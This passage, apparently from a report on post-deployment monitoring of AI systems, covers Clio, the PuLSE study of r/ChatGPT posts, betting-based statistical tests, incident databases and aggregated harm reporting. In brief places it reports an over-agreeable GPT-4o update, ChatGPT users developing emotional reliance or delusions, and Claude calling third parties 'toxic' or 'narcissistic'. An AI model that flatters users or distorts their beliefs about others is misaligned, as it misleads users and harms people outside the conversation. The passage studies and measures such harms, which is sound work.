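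There is less evidence that Clio finds unforeseen harms. Anthropic ran it after enabling Claude to operate a computer in October 2024, because staff accepted that they could not predict every risk. Tamkin and colleagues report that this helped refine the safeguards, but they do not name a new kind of harm that Clio uncovered. Anthropic also used Clio before the 2024 US elections, and most of the activity the company then removed was ordinary campaigning, which its rules already prohibited.

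Anthropic has since used Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, for several kinds of research. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) matched Claude conversations to a US government list of work tasks, and Sharma and colleagues used the tool in their study of disempowerment. In the 2026 pilot, each outside group studied about 250,000 conversations. A Stanford University team found that over half of the conversations it studied involved people delegating work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves.

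Cluster labels can make things look worse than they are. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one, however small, and the resulting clusters will overstate how often things go wrong. Researchers can avoid this by letting the model answer "nothing notable". The instructions for writing labels also tell Claude to slightly prefer clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour. That suits a safety team that would rather check a false alarm than miss a real problem, but it makes the clusters a poor basis for estimating how common a harm is.

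### Three years of posts about ChatGPT

Few researchers outside the companies can study conversation records, but anyone can read public posts. In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts made between December 2022 and November 2025 on a Reddit forum that opened the day after ChatGPT's launch. They left out deleted posts, posts by moderators, and posts with fewer than ten words or fewer than two comments.

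K-means puts each text into exactly one group, which suits forum posts badly because a post can be about several things. Dai and colleagues instead used a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that compresses its input into a code and then tries to rebuild the input from that code. Here the input was a post's vector and the code had 128 entries, called features. For any one post, the network could use only four of them, which is what makes it "sparse". Training made the rebuilt vectors as close as possible to the originals, by minimising this error:

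error = Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

x is a post's vector, x̂ is the rebuilt version and x̄ is the average vector of all posts. An error of 0 means a perfect reconstruction, and an error of 1 means that the network does no better than if it guessed the average every time. With only four features available per post, the network does best when each feature stands for something that recurs in many posts, such as login problems. A post by someone who uses ChatGPT as a therapist but worries about who can read the chats could count towards both therapy and privacy.

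The researchers then used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to describe each feature and identify which posts showed it. They set aside 42 features that were too generic, too rare, or about images and product releases, which left 86. The choice of algorithm seems to have mattered little. K-means produced a direct match for 83 of the original 128 features, and the therapy feature appeared with every method they tried.

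To see how each topic changed, Dai and colleagues calculated its share of each day's posts, smoothed this over 30 days, and fitted a line that could bend only at major OpenAI releases:

λ(t) = β₀ + Σ γⱼ max(0, t − τⱼ)

λ(t) is the estimated share on day t, β₀ is the starting share, τⱼ is the date of release j and γⱼ is the change of slope at that release. Before a release, its term is zero. Suppose that a topic starts at 0.7% of posts and stays there until a release at which the slope rises by 0.004 percentage points a day. After 500 days the line will have reached 2.7%. If the slope then falls by 0.004 at another release, the line becomes flat again.

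The procedure could place bends at twelve possible dates, and it added them only while they noticeably improved the fit. The researchers repeated it on 100 random resamplings of the posts and counted a bend as stable if it appeared in at least half of the resamplings. They separately tested whether a topic's share had changed by more than 10% over the whole period.

Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy and posts about feeling attached to it both had a stable bend on 13 May 2024, the day OpenAI released its GPT-4o model. Before then these topics were present but small. By the fitted trends, each grew about fivefold over the period, while many everyday topics shrank:

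| Topic | Share of posts in January 2023 | Later share |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support or therapy | 0.7% | 3.0% (November 2025) |
| Attachment or companionship | 0.6% | 3.8% (peak, April 2025) |
| Romantic relationships with AI | 0.4% | 0.9% (November 2025) |
| Programming | 5.0% | 1.6% (November 2025) |
| Education or studying | 5.1% | 1.2% (November 2025) |

Therapy and companionship were largely separate topics, with 2,253 posts about therapy, 2,926 about companionship and only 364 about both. About 20% of posts about therapy alone included a story of ChatGPT's positive impact, compared with 1.8% of all posts. In posts about companionship, users more often gave ChatGPT a name or discussed whether it was conscious. Growth in either topic is therefore a sign that something is changing, but it is little evidence of whether the change is good or bad.

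The rise is too large to be explained by a drop in posts on other topics. The forum changed a rule in mid-2024 that probably reduced posts about users' own projects, but those posts fell only from 4.2% to 1.7% of the total, which would raise every other share by less than 3% of its value. For a topic's share to grow fivefold with no more posts about it, the total number of posts would have to fall by four-fifths, and it did not fall by nearly that much.

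It is less certain that GPT-4o caused the rise. Because the line can bend only on the twelve chosen dates, a change that began a few weeks before or after GPT-4o's release might still appear to start on that date. For instance, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT a memory of past conversations in April 2024, which could also make it feel more like a companion. Dai and colleagues call the timing striking but make no formal causal claim.

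### Daily monitoring with PuLSE

All this is hindsight. To test whether someone could have noticed at the time, Dai and colleagues built a monitoring method called PuLSE (Public and Longitudinal Signals for Evaluation) and ran it on the same posts in the order in which they had appeared. It works as follows:

1. **Set a baseline.** PuLSE trains a sparse autoencoder, this time with 64 features, on the first 16 weeks of posts and records its reconstruction error.
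2. **Test whether the features still fit.** Every day it calculates the error on the new posts. If there is enough evidence that this exceeds the recorded error by more than 5% (a "tolerance" of 1.05), it raises an alert and trains a new set of features on all posts so far.
3. **Test chosen features for growth.** A person picks the features to follow. PuLSE compares each one's share of new posts with its average up to the day when tracking began, and raises an alert if there is enough evidence of growth beyond the same 5% tolerance.
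4. **Let people decide what to do.** They may investigate, follow another feature or do nothing. They can also restart the tests when a new model comes out, so that a later alert reflects only what has happened since.

Step 2 led to new features only three times, in September 2023, April 2024 and April 2025. The changes were sensible. For example, the first update added a feature for ChatGPT's plugins, and the last replaced the feature for Google's Bard with one for Gemini, its new name. Step 2 keeps the descriptions of the forum accurate, but step 3 is needed because step 2 may not detect that a familiar topic is becoming more common.

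Checking for patterns every day makes it harder to decide how much evidence is enough. Someone who runs an ordinary test at the 5% level on each day's new posts should expect a false alarm about every 20 days, just as someone who tests 20 subgroups should expect about one. Testing all the posts so far each day would give fewer false alarms, but with enough checks the result would still eventually cross the 5% threshold by chance.

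PuLSE avoids this with anytime-valid tests, which one can understand as a series of bets. The test starts with a capital of 1 and bets each day that the topic's share will be above the tolerated level. The capital on day t is:

Kₜ = Kₜ₋₁ × (1 + λₜ(xₜ − m))

xₜ is the topic's share of that day's posts and m is the tolerated level, which is 1.05 times the historical average. λₜ is now the size of the bet, between 0 and 1, and the test sets it using only earlier days. If the topic has not really grown beyond m, then xₜ − m is zero or negative on average, so no way of betting can be expected to make money. A mathematical result called Ville's inequality says that the chance of such capital *ever* reaching 1/α is at most α. Dai and colleagues set α, the error level, at 0.1, so the test raises an alert when the capital reaches 10. Because the 10% limit covers all days together, people can look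 at the result daily for years and stop whenever they like.

If they follow several features, they divide the error level among the features. With three features, the capital for each has to reach 30 instead of 10. Suppose that a topic's share is 5 percentage points above the tolerated level every day and they always make the largest bet. The capital then grows by 5% a day, and passes 10 after 48 days and 30 after 70.

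The same arithmetic shows that the published version is very slow to detect changes in rare topics. If a topic doubled from 0.1% to 0.2% of posts, the capital would grow by less than 0.1% a day and take more than six years to reach 10. The guarantee would still hold with much larger bets, up to 1/m, so anyone looking for rare harms should probably allow them.

The guarantee also covers only chance fluctuations. If a television programme about AI therapists prompts a wave of posts, the alert will be statistically correct even if nobody's use of ChatGPT has changed. A related test can look for patterns in reports that people submit deliberately, but similar problems arise there.

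### How early was the alert?

The feature that mattered most came from the set trained in April 2024, and its label was "emotional reliance on AI as therapist or confidant". The headline result is that PuLSE would have raised an alert about it on 29 October 2024. That date assumes that someone was following three features. The alert comes earlier or later depending on how many features share the error level:

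| Features followed at once | Capital needed for an alert | Date of the therapy alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 October 2024 |
| 3 | 30 | 29 October 2024 |
| 10 | 100 | 14 November 2024 |
| 64 | 640 | 17 December 2024 |

These dates are for a test that started in April 2024. Starting it at GPT-4o's release instead moves them by a day at most.

The October alert came about six months before OpenAI withdrew its over-agreeable update to GPT-4o, but it was hardly the first sign. OpenAI's own safety document for GPT-4o, from August 2024, had a section on emotional reliance, and Dai and colleagues cite a *Washington Post* article on AI therapy from 25 October. It is unclear what OpenAI knew internally, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in August 2025 that the company had been tracking such use closely "for the past year or so". PuLSE would therefore have been ahead of the company's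 public action and most of the public debate. It would also have provided a measured trend, whereas the few journalists following the issue had mostly personal stories.

A more serious objection is that the researchers picked the features closest to therapy by hand, after finding in the full data that therapy had grown. Somebody monitoring the forum in the spring of 2024 might have followed cheating in schools or election misinformation instead. The table partly answers this objection, since it shows that following all 64 features would have delayed the alert by only seven weeks. But anyone following them all would also have received alerts about every other topic that grew. A feature for gratitude towards ChatGPT, from the previous set, would have raised an alert at about the same time as the therapy feature, and Dai and colleagues admit that it is unclear whether anyone would then have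 thought gratitude important for society. They do not report how many alerts all 64 features would have produced, which matters because an alert about therapy is much less likely to get attention if it is one of forty.

Detection also depended on the quality of the features. The earliest set, from March 2023, contained one about using ChatGPT as a therapist, but tests on it never raised an alert, even when it was the only feature followed. It was probably too weak to recognise how people later wrote about therapy. The closest match in the second set, "medical and psychological advice", would have raised an alert only in February 2025, with three features followed from September 2023. Three months after GPT-4o's release, nobody could have known which of these sets was good enough.

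The study therefore shows that the signal was present in public data and that a fairly simple test could detect it, but not that a team without hindsight would have chosen the right feature or taken the alert seriously. The method's future alerts will be a better test, and the researchers run a public website that applies it to new posts every day.

People who post on Reddit also tend to be younger and better educated than the general population, and more of them are white and male. The posts came from 89,346 accounts, most of which posted only once, and only 32 posted more than 50 times, so a few obsessive members do not dominate the forum. The rise in emotional posts therefore reflects thousands of people, all of whom chose to write about ChatGPT in public.

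### Common uses and important ones

Companionship seems to be a less common use in OpenAI's own data. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) had a language model sort about 1.1 million messages from May 2024 to June 2025 into 24 fixed categories. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of the messages, and games and role play another 0.4%. They call the share for companionship and social-emotional issues fairly small, and suggest that an earlier ranking mistakenly put therapy and companionship first because it relied on online posts.

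Yet emotional use was prominent when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. In the week after the release, 1,332 posts on r/ChatGPT expressed frustration with a product version, complained about the removal of GPT-4o or reported missing conversations. Dai and colleagues found emotional engagement in at least 406 of them (30.5%). Of these, 164 were directly about therapy or companionship. After sorting the posts more finely, they linked the other 242 to matters such as grief or the loss of a companion-like relationship.

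Dividing 30.5% by 1.9% does not show that emotional use is 16 times as important as it looks, because the first figure is a share of complaints on one forum in an exceptional week and the second is a share of all messages over a year. People who have lost a companion also have more reason to post than people who get slightly worse spreadsheet formulas. But this also makes the complaints informative, because they show what people cared about enough to write about, while a count of messages gives a request for a recipe the same weight as a conversation that stops someone from harming themselves.

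Even 1.9% of messages is roughly 50 million a day, because ChatGPT's users sent about 2.6 billion a day in June 2025. A small share of messages can also come from a large share of people. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) found that 26.7% of the survey respondents who described their use of ChatGPT had used it for mental health support. The two results are compatible. For example, if 100 people each send 100 messages, and 27 of them each send seven about their mental health, then 27% of the people send such messages, but these are only 1.9% of the total.

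The fixed categories may also hide some emotional use. Each message goes into only one category, so a request for help with a letter to an estranged sister could count as personal writing, and a question about panic attacks could count as health or self-care. This kind of classifier can show growth in the categories its designers chose, but it cannot be used to find new ones.

Public posts mislead in the other direction, because people stop writing about things once they become ordinary. Posts about education fell to 1.2% of the forum, while tutoring and teaching accounted for about 10% of the messages that Chatterji and colleagues classified. Anyone who relied on the forum alone might conclude that students were losing interest in ChatGPT. This makes posts less useful for continuous evaluation, because a habit such as letting a chatbot do one's homework may have its largest effects after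 people have stopped posting about it.

### What usage records leave out

A transcript does not reliably show what the user intends. Someone who asks which medicines are dangerous together may be caring for a sick parent or planning to hurt somebody. Tamkin and colleagues add that people can spread a harmful project over several companies' models, so each company sees only innocent-looking parts. They also warn that Clio cannot prove a behaviour is absent, and that it is of little use for finding a single case of extreme misuse because it looks for patterns across many conversations.

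Conversation records also don't show what people do after closing the app. An OpenAI study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), partly addressed this by surveying users inside ChatGPT. It linked the answers of heavy users of the voice mode to automatic classifications of their conversations, without anyone reading the chats. Combining the two sources reveals more than either alone, but the results depend on who answers a pop-up survey and how well they understand their own state of mind.

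Chatterji and colleagues excluded users who gave their age as under 18, those who had opted out of sharing their messages for training, and those who were not logged in, as well as any deleted conversations. There are good reasons for each exclusion, but the results provide almost no information about teenagers. They may also underestimate emotional use, since people seem more likely to delete a conversation about their marriage than one about a recipe.

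Chatbots can also affect people who do not use them. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues rated as likely to distort beliefs, the beliefs were most often about what another person was thinking or feeling. Sometimes Claude told users that a person they knew was "toxic" or "narcissistic". That person may lose a friend or partner as a result, but the records contain only the user's description of them. They might not know that a chatbot was involved, so they would not post about it.

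One company's usage records are a poor guide to how people use another company's AI. Chatterji and colleagues found that computer programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, compared with about a third of work-related conversations with Claude in Anthropic's data. Part of the gap exists because the two figures count different things, but part probably reflects different users. Both companies also excluded business customers from these studies, which leaves out many cases where an employer or public office uses AI to make decisions about other people.

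Open-weight models may leave no usage records, and then public posts are among the few sources left. A search like Dai and colleagues' would work on a forum for such a model, but it would find only users who wanted to talk about what they were doing.

### Privacy and detail

More detailed records would fill some of these gaps, but they could also expose what people tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and affairs. Clio protects users' privacy in four ways. The model leaves out private details when it summarises a conversation, and again when it describes a cluster. Clio discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations, and a final check removes any description that still contains private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final clusters.

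The minimum cluster size probably hides the most detail. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), which compares how people in different places use Claude, only included clusters of requests with at least 500 conversations and 250 accounts. In a sample of 250,000 conversations, a minimum of 500 hides anything rarer than 1 in 500. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, which occurs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, would appear in only about 190 of them and be hidden. Sharma and colleagues could count it because they had defined it beforehand and had a model look for it in a larger sample. A new, equally common harm that nobody had thought to define would be much easier to miss.

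For safety investigations, Anthropic avoids this loss of detail by switching off the minimum sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to individual accounts. This is reasonable if the aim is to ban spammers. Giving outsiders the same access would be alarming, but without it the people most independent of the company see the least detail.

Lower limits would risk identifying people, even if nobody published a name. Suppose a report says that, in a cluster of 100 conversations, 70% of users showed low frustration and 29% showed medium frustration, but omits the "high" category because it is too small. A reader can work out that one user was highly frustrated. That is harmless by itself, but the same reasoning about a rare illness in a small group might identify someone.

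Differential privacy offers stronger protection by adding random noise, so that the results would be almost the same with or without any one person's data. Tamkin and colleagues considered it difficult to apply to written descriptions and relied on testing their safeguards instead. *Urania* (2025) has since introduced the first method for summarising chatbot conversations with a differential privacy guarantee. The noise has little effect on a topic with a million conversations but can hide a topic with fifty, so the summaries lose detail. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how an attacker could extract private information from summaries like Clio's.

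For its pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the clusters it was about to publish. The team could not identify anyone, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project. Anthropic considers this harmless, but plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially in future studies. This will make the data safer but also hide more of the small patterns that might be early signs of a problem.

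Public posts avoid some of these restrictions, since researchers can read every word. But Dai and colleagues mostly published invented examples instead of real posts, because people who describe a breakdown on a forum have not agreed to appear in a scientific paper. People who deliberately report a problem, by contrast, can choose which details to share, including those that Clio would remove, and can agree to answer further questions.

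## Turning individual reports into evidence about a system

When a bank's software rejects a loan application, the applicant can complain, but she cannot tell from her own case whether the software is unfair to people like her. The bank may have had a good reason, or she may be one of thousands with the same grievance. Someone who collected these complaints and compared the people who made them with everyone who applied could begin to find out which.

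*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026; first published in 2025) proposes aggregated individual reporting, which turns individual reports into evidence about a system. Each scheme covers one system, such as ChatGPT or a credit-scoring algorithm that several banks share. Reports come from people the system affects, who can include people who never use it, such as the family of a ChatGPT user. An administrator runs the scheme and decides who can report and which questions the form includes.

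People report specific experiences with the system, the administrator combines the reports over time to describe how the system behaves, and certain results lead to action. An ordinary complaints desk collects reports but answers them one at a time, so it can miss that a thousand people had the same problem. Companies that run "bug bounties", which pay outsiders for finding flaws, also mostly fix each flaw separately. Dai, Raji and colleagues knew of no public scheme that did all three for an AI system in mainstream use.

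### Who collects the reports

The administrator can be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outsider such as a charity or a regulator:

| Administrator | Example | What it knows besides the reports | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI, for ChatGPT | Usage records and the dates of updates | Change or withdraw the system |
| Client organisation | A hospital, for software that writes medical notes | How its own staff use the system | Change its rules of use and press the supplier for a fix |
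| Outsider | A charity, for a bank's lending algorithm | Very little | Publish its findings or support a lawsuit |

The developer is in the best position to check a report. OpenAI, for example, could see whether the reporter has an account, read the conversation with their permission, and look up whether it had updated the model the day before. An outsider would usually have to take the reporter's word for all of this, and might not even know how many people use the system.

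But the developer also has the most reason not to look for harms. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that companies avoid documenting harms because people who sue them can demand the documents in court. He points to a March 2026 trial in which a jury found Meta and Google liable over social media addiction; roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. Many companies do collect complaints and bug reports, but they don't call them incidents. McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. This may well make products safer, but outsiders would learn little from it.

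A client organisation has less stake in the product's reputation and can quickly change how its staff use the product. But it sees only its own cases, so it could easily mistake a rare fault for bad luck.

Outsiders often struggle to fund this work. UberCheats, a browser extension that checked couriers' pay, no longer exists. Hosting costs for the AI Incident Database, which McGregor founded, jumped in December 2025. The database is now seeking sponsors among companies that sell AI governance and compliance services, and offers them direct input into its development (McGregor, 2026, *Funding the AIID*). Sponsorship could keep the database running, but some sponsors may have clients whose failures belong in it.

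### Why incident databases rarely do this job

Incident databases are growing quickly. Entry numbers in the AI Incident Database had reached 1828 by mid-November 2026. On 5 December, the monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, showed about 19,660 incidents and hazards. A hazard is an event that could plausibly have led to harm.

But the entries concern many unrelated systems and differ greatly in scale. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 entries that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026. One concerns Discord's moderation software, which reportedly banned more than 8,000 users wrongly over harmless images. Another, also counted as one incident, concerns scammers who reportedly used an AI-generated picture of a missing puppy to ask a Florida couple for a fraudulent vet payment.

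The totals also depend on where the editors look. Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's election and worked backwards through the local news, which produced a cluster of entries from Kosovo. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harms occurred. His search was worthwhile because the international press had largely ignored these cases, but the cluster does not show that Kosovo has an unusual problem with AI.

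The OECD uses software instead of editors to classify events. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day, and language models classify which AI-related events count as incidents or hazards. The monitor adds articles to an event for up to four days, which suits a crash or a scam better than a harm that builds up slowly. Because the monitor's data come from news articles, the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) describes changes in media coverage.

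Researchers at MIT run a tracker that again uses language models, this time to sort the AI Incident Database's entries by type and severity. It makes the entries easier to search but adds no new ones. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models agreed with the experts' final ratings at least that well, but this is weak evidence that the models are reliable, because the experts agreed so little with each other and rated only ten incidents.

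The databases are good evidence that a kind of harm can happen, which helps people decide what to test for. To learn how often a particular system causes harm, or whom it harms most, an administrator needs reports about that system and some idea of who uses it.

### A group's share of reports

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, worked out how reports could show that a system harms one group more than others. Let μ be the group's share of all reports and μ₀ its share of everyone who uses the system. The administrator flags the group once there is enough evidence that

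μ / μ₀ > β

where β is a threshold that the administrator chooses. If a group makes up 10% of loan applicants but 17.5% of the people who report, the ratio is 1.75.

A high ratio might mean that the group suffers more harm, or only that its members are readier to complain. The difference depends on how many reports the group files per harm. Let ρ be the number of reports per harm in the whole population and ρ_G the number in the group. By Bayes' rule, μ/μ₀ equals the group's reporting rate divided by the average reporting rate. The group's relative risk, meaning its rate of harm divided by the average rate, is therefore

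relative risk = (μ / μ₀) × (ρ / ρ_G)

If the group files at most b times as many reports per harm as the average, then ρ/ρ_G is at least 1/b. For a group whose ratio is at least β, this gives

relative risk ≥ β / b

Suppose a million people apply for loans, the software wrongly rejects 10,000 of them, and 1,000 people report it, which is 0.1 reports per wrong rejection. The group has 100,000 applicants and files 175 of the reports. If b is 1.25, the group files at most 0.125 reports per wrong rejection, so its 175 reports imply at least 1,400 wrong rejections. Its rate of wrong rejection is then at least 1.4%, compared with 1% overall. This gives a relative risk of at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4, where 1.75 is the group's share of reports (17.5%) divided by its share of applicants (10%).

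The conclusion weakens quickly if b is larger:

| Most reports per harm the group might file, relative to the average (b) | Minimum relative risk when β = 1.75 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 |
| 1.25 | 1.4 |
| 1.5 | 1.17 |
| 1.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.875 |

At b = 1.75 the group may be at no more risk than anyone else, and at b = 2 it could be safer than average. The reports would look the same in every row, so the administrator has to get b from another source or assume it. False reports also matter, because they raise the number of reports per harm even if the people who were harmed report at the usual rate.

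This comparison cannot detect a harm that falls on everyone equally. If OpenAI had collected reports about its over-agreeable GPT-4o update, it might have received a great many, with each group sending its usual share. The comparison also cannot flag a group that makes up more than 1/β of the users, because no group can send more than 100% of the reports. With β = 2, it cannot flag any group that makes up more than half of the users.

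### Betting on each report

Because reports arrive one at a time, Dai, Gradu and colleagues use an anytime-valid betting test like PuLSE's, with a separate capital for each group. The tolerated level here is βμ₀, and each report counts as 1 if it comes from the group being tested and 0 otherwise. The groups share the error level, as PuLSE's features do.

Suppose a group makes up 10% of users, β is 2, and the test always makes the largest bet. Each report from the group multiplies the capital by 1.8, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.8. If 20% of reports come from the group, which is the threshold, the capital stays the same on average. If half come from the group, the capital grows by about 20% per report. With 29 groups and α = 0.1, the capital has to reach 290, which takes about 31 reports at that rate.

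### The test on vaccine reports

To try this on real reports, Dai, Gradu and colleagues used the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), in which the US government collects reports of health problems after vaccination. COVID-19 vaccines slightly raise the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, and young men are the most affected. The researchers selected the COVID-19 vaccine reports that mentioned myocarditis, put them in the order in which VAERS had received them, and tested 29 groups by age and sex. The betting test gave these results:

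| β | Men aged 18–29 flagged after | Boys aged 12–17 flagged after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61 reports (23 March 2021) | 241 reports (8 May 2021) |
| 2.5 | 69 reports (28 March 2021) | 259 reports (11 May 2021) |
| 3 | 80 reports (5 April 2021) | 302 reports (15 May 2021) |

The test flagged men aged 18–29 as over-represented before any other group at every threshold. It flagged boys later, partly because regulators did not authorise a vaccine for ages 12 to 15 until 10 May. The early result does not seem to be due to chance in the order of the reports. When the researchers shuffled the reports 100 times, with β = 2, the test flagged some group within the first 100 reports in about 80 of the shuffles.

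This is impressively fast, given that the studies confirming young men as the most affected group came later. But the researchers had already chosen to examine myocarditis. They suggest that doctors' early case reports could have prompted someone to examine it, although it is unclear whether anyone would have done so by 23 March. The test shows how quickly the reports could be used to identify who was at risk once someone knew which condition to look for.

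Testing for 1,000 conditions at once across 29 groups would raise the capital required from 290 to 290,000, but in the example above this would only increase the number of reports needed from 31 to about 69. The greater difficulty would be the number of alerts, since many ordinary complaints are more common in some age groups than in others. Young men, for example, could be over-represented among myocarditis reports because they get myocarditis more often even without a vaccine. People who monitor vaccines therefore usually compare reports with the condition's historical rate, which this test does not do.

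### The test on mortgage data

AI developers have nothing like VAERS, so the researchers' other example, on mortgage lending, uses simulated reports. The news site The Markup had found racial disparities in 2019 US mortgage approvals, even between applicants in similar financial positions. Dai, Gradu and colleagues used data on 183,000 applicants to three large lenders and counted a denial as a harm if the applicant had a healthy debt-to-income ratio. They then simulated who would complain and tested 115 groups defined by race, sex and age.

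In one simulation, 90% of the denied applicants with healthy finances reported, but only 10% of those with the weakest finances did. In another, everyone who was denied reported. In a third, the researchers reversed the pattern, so that most reports came from people whom the lender had more reason to turn down. The table gives averages over 100 random orderings for the betting test:

| Who reported | Reports before the first alert (β = 1.2) | True relative risk of the flagged group | Reports before the first alert (β = 1.8) | True relative risk of the flagged group |
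|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly those with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425* | 1.98 |
| Everyone denied a loan | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly those with the weakest finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

*One of the 100 runs produced no alert within 40,000 reports.

The test flagged groups with a high risk even when reports were misleading, a much better result than the mathematics guarantees. In the last row, one group filed 2.7 times as many reports per harm as the average, so with β = 1.8 the guaranteed relative risk is only 1.8/2.7, or 0.67. Real reports might be more misleading than the simulated ones, and a faster but cruder test failed in one case. When β was 1.6 and reports came mostly from those with the weakest finances, it flagged groups whose average relative risk was only 1.05.

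A higher threshold, β, finds groups that are more severely harmed but takes far longer. Dai, Gradu and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a low threshold and raising it, which doesn't weaken the test's guarantee. Thousands of reports may still be hard to get, because few real people are as willing to complain as the simulated applicants. Debt is also only one factor lenders consider, so a flagged group would be a reason to investigate a bank, not proof that it had discriminated.

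### What reporting schemes have changed

The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) shows how individual reports can reveal side effects when somebody is responsible for looking at them together. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Food and Drug Administration run it. Patients may report problems, while manufacturers and health workers must report certain ones. Staff look for side effects that appear unusually often with a particular vaccine, then investigate them. They first found several side effects this way. Doctors had already described cases of myocarditis, but analysis of VAERS reports later helped show that the risk was concentrated in young men.

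Individual reports are harder to turn into evidence about chatbots than about vaccines. Officials know roughly how many people received each vaccine, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many teenagers use ChatGPT for emotional support. Doctors also can't diagnose a loss of autonomy the way they can diagnose myocarditis.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has far more reports but mainly handles them one by one. It forwards each complaint to the company, which has to respond. Companies responded on time to 99.6% of complaints in 2025, according to the law firm Orrick (2026), citing the CFPB's annual report. The process often helps the person who complained. The three national credit bureaus, which keep the records that lenders check, closed 2.1 million complaints that year with non-monetary relief, such as correcting a record, according to the CFPB.

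Sources disagree about whether the complaints also lead to wider change. Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that resulted from patterns in the complaints, although academics have found worrying trends in the data. An official at the Consumer Federation of America (2026), an advocacy group, calls the system a "critical early warning system" for state attorneys general. Both could be right if officials use complaints to decide what to investigate and then build their cases on other evidence.

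In August 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) said it would stop publishing people's written accounts because they were one-sided (Berry, 2026, *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*). Complaints are one-sided, and a false one can damage a company. But the accounts had informed several investigations by the news organisation ProPublica (Jacobs, 2026, *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers*). They are also the part of a complaint most likely to reveal something new, because a drop-down menu lists only problems that somebody has already thought of.

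Two smaller projects collected evidence about particular algorithms. RegretsReporter, a browser extension from the non-profit Mozilla, let people report YouTube videos they regretted watching. In 2021, Mozilla found that YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of these videos, and that people in non-English-speaking countries were worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed its algorithm because of the study. FairFare collects data on what ride-hailing companies pay their drivers. Its figures helped drivers to organise and, according to Dai, Raji and colleagues, directly affected legislation.

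Both projects measured something specific that people already suspected, so they would have been less useful for finding unforeseen problems. But many drivers' pay records are much harder for a company to dismiss than one driver's story. FairFare's statistics also reached organisers and legislators who could put pressure on the companies, whereas Mozilla mostly had to hope that YouTube would act.

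Complaints can occasionally prompt action without a formal reporting scheme. Dai, Raji and colleagues suggest that likes and reposts on X roughly aggregated complaints about the GPT-4o update, and so helped to persuade OpenAI to withdraw it. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed "spiritual delusions" while using ChatGPT, but these reports drew no comparably decisive response. The difference may be due as much to the available remedy as to how the complaints were aggregated, since OpenAI could reverse an update in a day but had no quick fix for delusions that had developed over weeks. Still, social media favours problems that are funny or shocking and easy to show in a screenshot, so posts about a chatbot that gives slightly worse medical advice in Portuguese would probably not spread widely.

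### Doctors' reports about an AI scribe

*Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang et al., 2025) reports the closest test of such a scheme on a generative AI product. An AI scribe listens to a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's notes. The researchers studied a scribe made by Abridge at a large US hospital system, where doctors could comment on each note inside the app. Between June 2024 and October 2025, 470 doctors used it in 50,123 appointments and left written comments on 467 of them.

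The researchers grouped the comments by topic and removed 77 that were unrelated to safety. Of the remaining 390 comments, 72 concerned medication errors, such as misspelled drug names, wrong doses and missing instructions for gradually stopping a drug. Others described diagnoses the patient did not have, or statements that the scribe had attributed to the wrong person. A separate survey of 279 doctors, most of whom used other companies' scribes, raised similar concerns. But some of these doctors said that scribes reduced mistakes, because doctors no longer had to type while listening.

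These are useful warnings, since a wrong dose in a patient's notes could do harm, but they are weak evidence of how common such errors are. Doctors reported medication errors in about 0.14% of appointments, but they may have corrected many others without mentioning them. Only 55 of the 470 doctors left comments, and one of them left 151, almost a third of the total. Sleep medicine was one of the largest topics, with 67 comments, apparently because a single specialist commented often. The scribe may be bad at sleep medicine, or this doctor may be unusually conscientious about reporting problems.

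The study also covers only part of the affected population. Patients could not comment in the app, although they would be the ones to take the wrong dose, and some might have noticed errors their doctor missed. Dai, Huang and colleagues do not report any change to the scribe or to the hospital's rules as a result of the comments. They wanted to find out whether such comments reveal safety problems, as a step towards a system that detects those problems as they arise. The study collects and aggregates reports, but somebody would still need to be responsible for acting on the results.

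### False and coordinated reports

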